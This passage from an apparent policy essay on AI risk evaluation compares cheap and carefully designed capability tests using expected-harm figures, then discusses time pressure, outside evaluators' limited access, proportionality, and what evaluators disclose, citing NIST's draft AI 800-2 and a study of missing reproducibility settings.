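| 20% | Designed | $2.30 million | $2.70 million |
| 5% | None | $2.50 million | – |
| 5% | Cheap | $1.84 million | $0.66 million |
| 5% | Designed | $0.95 million | $1.55 million |

When the initial chance of danger is 20%, the cheap test is worthless because the developer should add the safeguards whatever the result. A clean result lowers the chance only to about 14%, which still implies an expected harm of $6.8 million. Better precision doesn't help, because even with no false alarms, a clean result would leave a 13% chance of danger. A clean result from the designed test lowers the chance to under 3%, so the developer can release the model normally.

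When the initial chance is 5%, both tests are useful. The designed test is worth $0.89 million more, so the developer should choose it only if its extra cost, including any delay, is less than that. But if the harm were $500 million instead of $50 million, the developer should add safeguards even after a clean result from the cheap test, so that test would again be worthless.

Real developers don't know these probabilities and costs, and they may not bear the harm themselves. The calculation is still useful for finding tests that could not change the decision under any plausible figures.

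### Speed and access against unrecorded error

Time pressure is a good argument for quick tests. An evaluator with three days before a release can't run an eight-week trial, and a rough warning before release may be more useful than an accurate one afterwards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* similarly describes automated benchmarks as potentially most useful when time, expertise or resources are short. However, a short deadline doesn't reduce the bias. Evaluators can often still run a few dozen items with strong elicitation, and if they can't, they should report that the result applies only to plain instructions.

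Outside evaluators also often lack the access needed to fine-tune a model, inspect its activations or see records of its use, so they may only be able to analyse the scores they can get. Hugging Face adds that if only large AI companies can pay for reliable tests, evaluation will become concentrated in the companies that build the models. These are reasons to give outsiders more access and funding, but they don't show that outsiders' present data can answer every question.

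Advocates of designed evidence can rightly reply that cheap tests leave errors that no analysis of the same data would find. But there is always another scaffold to try, so this doesn't help evaluators decide when to stop. Regulators face the same question when deciding what to require of developers. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026), argue that without a method for judging when an evaluation is proportionate, regulators risk protecting the public too little or burdening companies too much.

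The European Commission (2026) describes comparing the two approaches as curves, where each point is a version of the approach, for instance one with more samples or more advanced techniques. This is a better way to plan than choosing one approach outright, because the first hundred cheap runs may be worth the money even if the next ten thousand are not. More elicitation can also stop being worth the money once several experienced teams have failed to improve a score.

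### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if evaluators report them. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should state what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or is a proxy, and how they will use the results, and that they should also report the uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

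The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing per-item results, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports both and also asks for repeated runs and worst-case results. Two agents can each succeed 70% of the time even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Developers can work on the first agent's known weaknesses, but an average score wouldn't show them which kind of agent they have.

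ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, adds conflicts of interest to the list. It also advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material and to keep a large share of test items private so that developers can't train on them. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more detail than the public.

Current reporting falls far short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results, mostly not specific to safety, for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

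To judge whether a low-budget test was good enough, readers also need to know the token limit, the stopping rule, how the evaluators treated unfinished runs, and the results of any paired subsample. Knowing how many settings the evaluators tried also helps, because a low score means more after 50 serious attempts to raise it than after one.

Disclosure can also save money. If one team publishes the item-by-item results of its cheap runs, with the exact settings, another team can rerun a random 100 items with strong elicitation and estimate the bias without paying for the cheap runs again. If the items are too dangerous to publish, the first team can share them privately with a trusted evaluator, who can rerun the sample instead.
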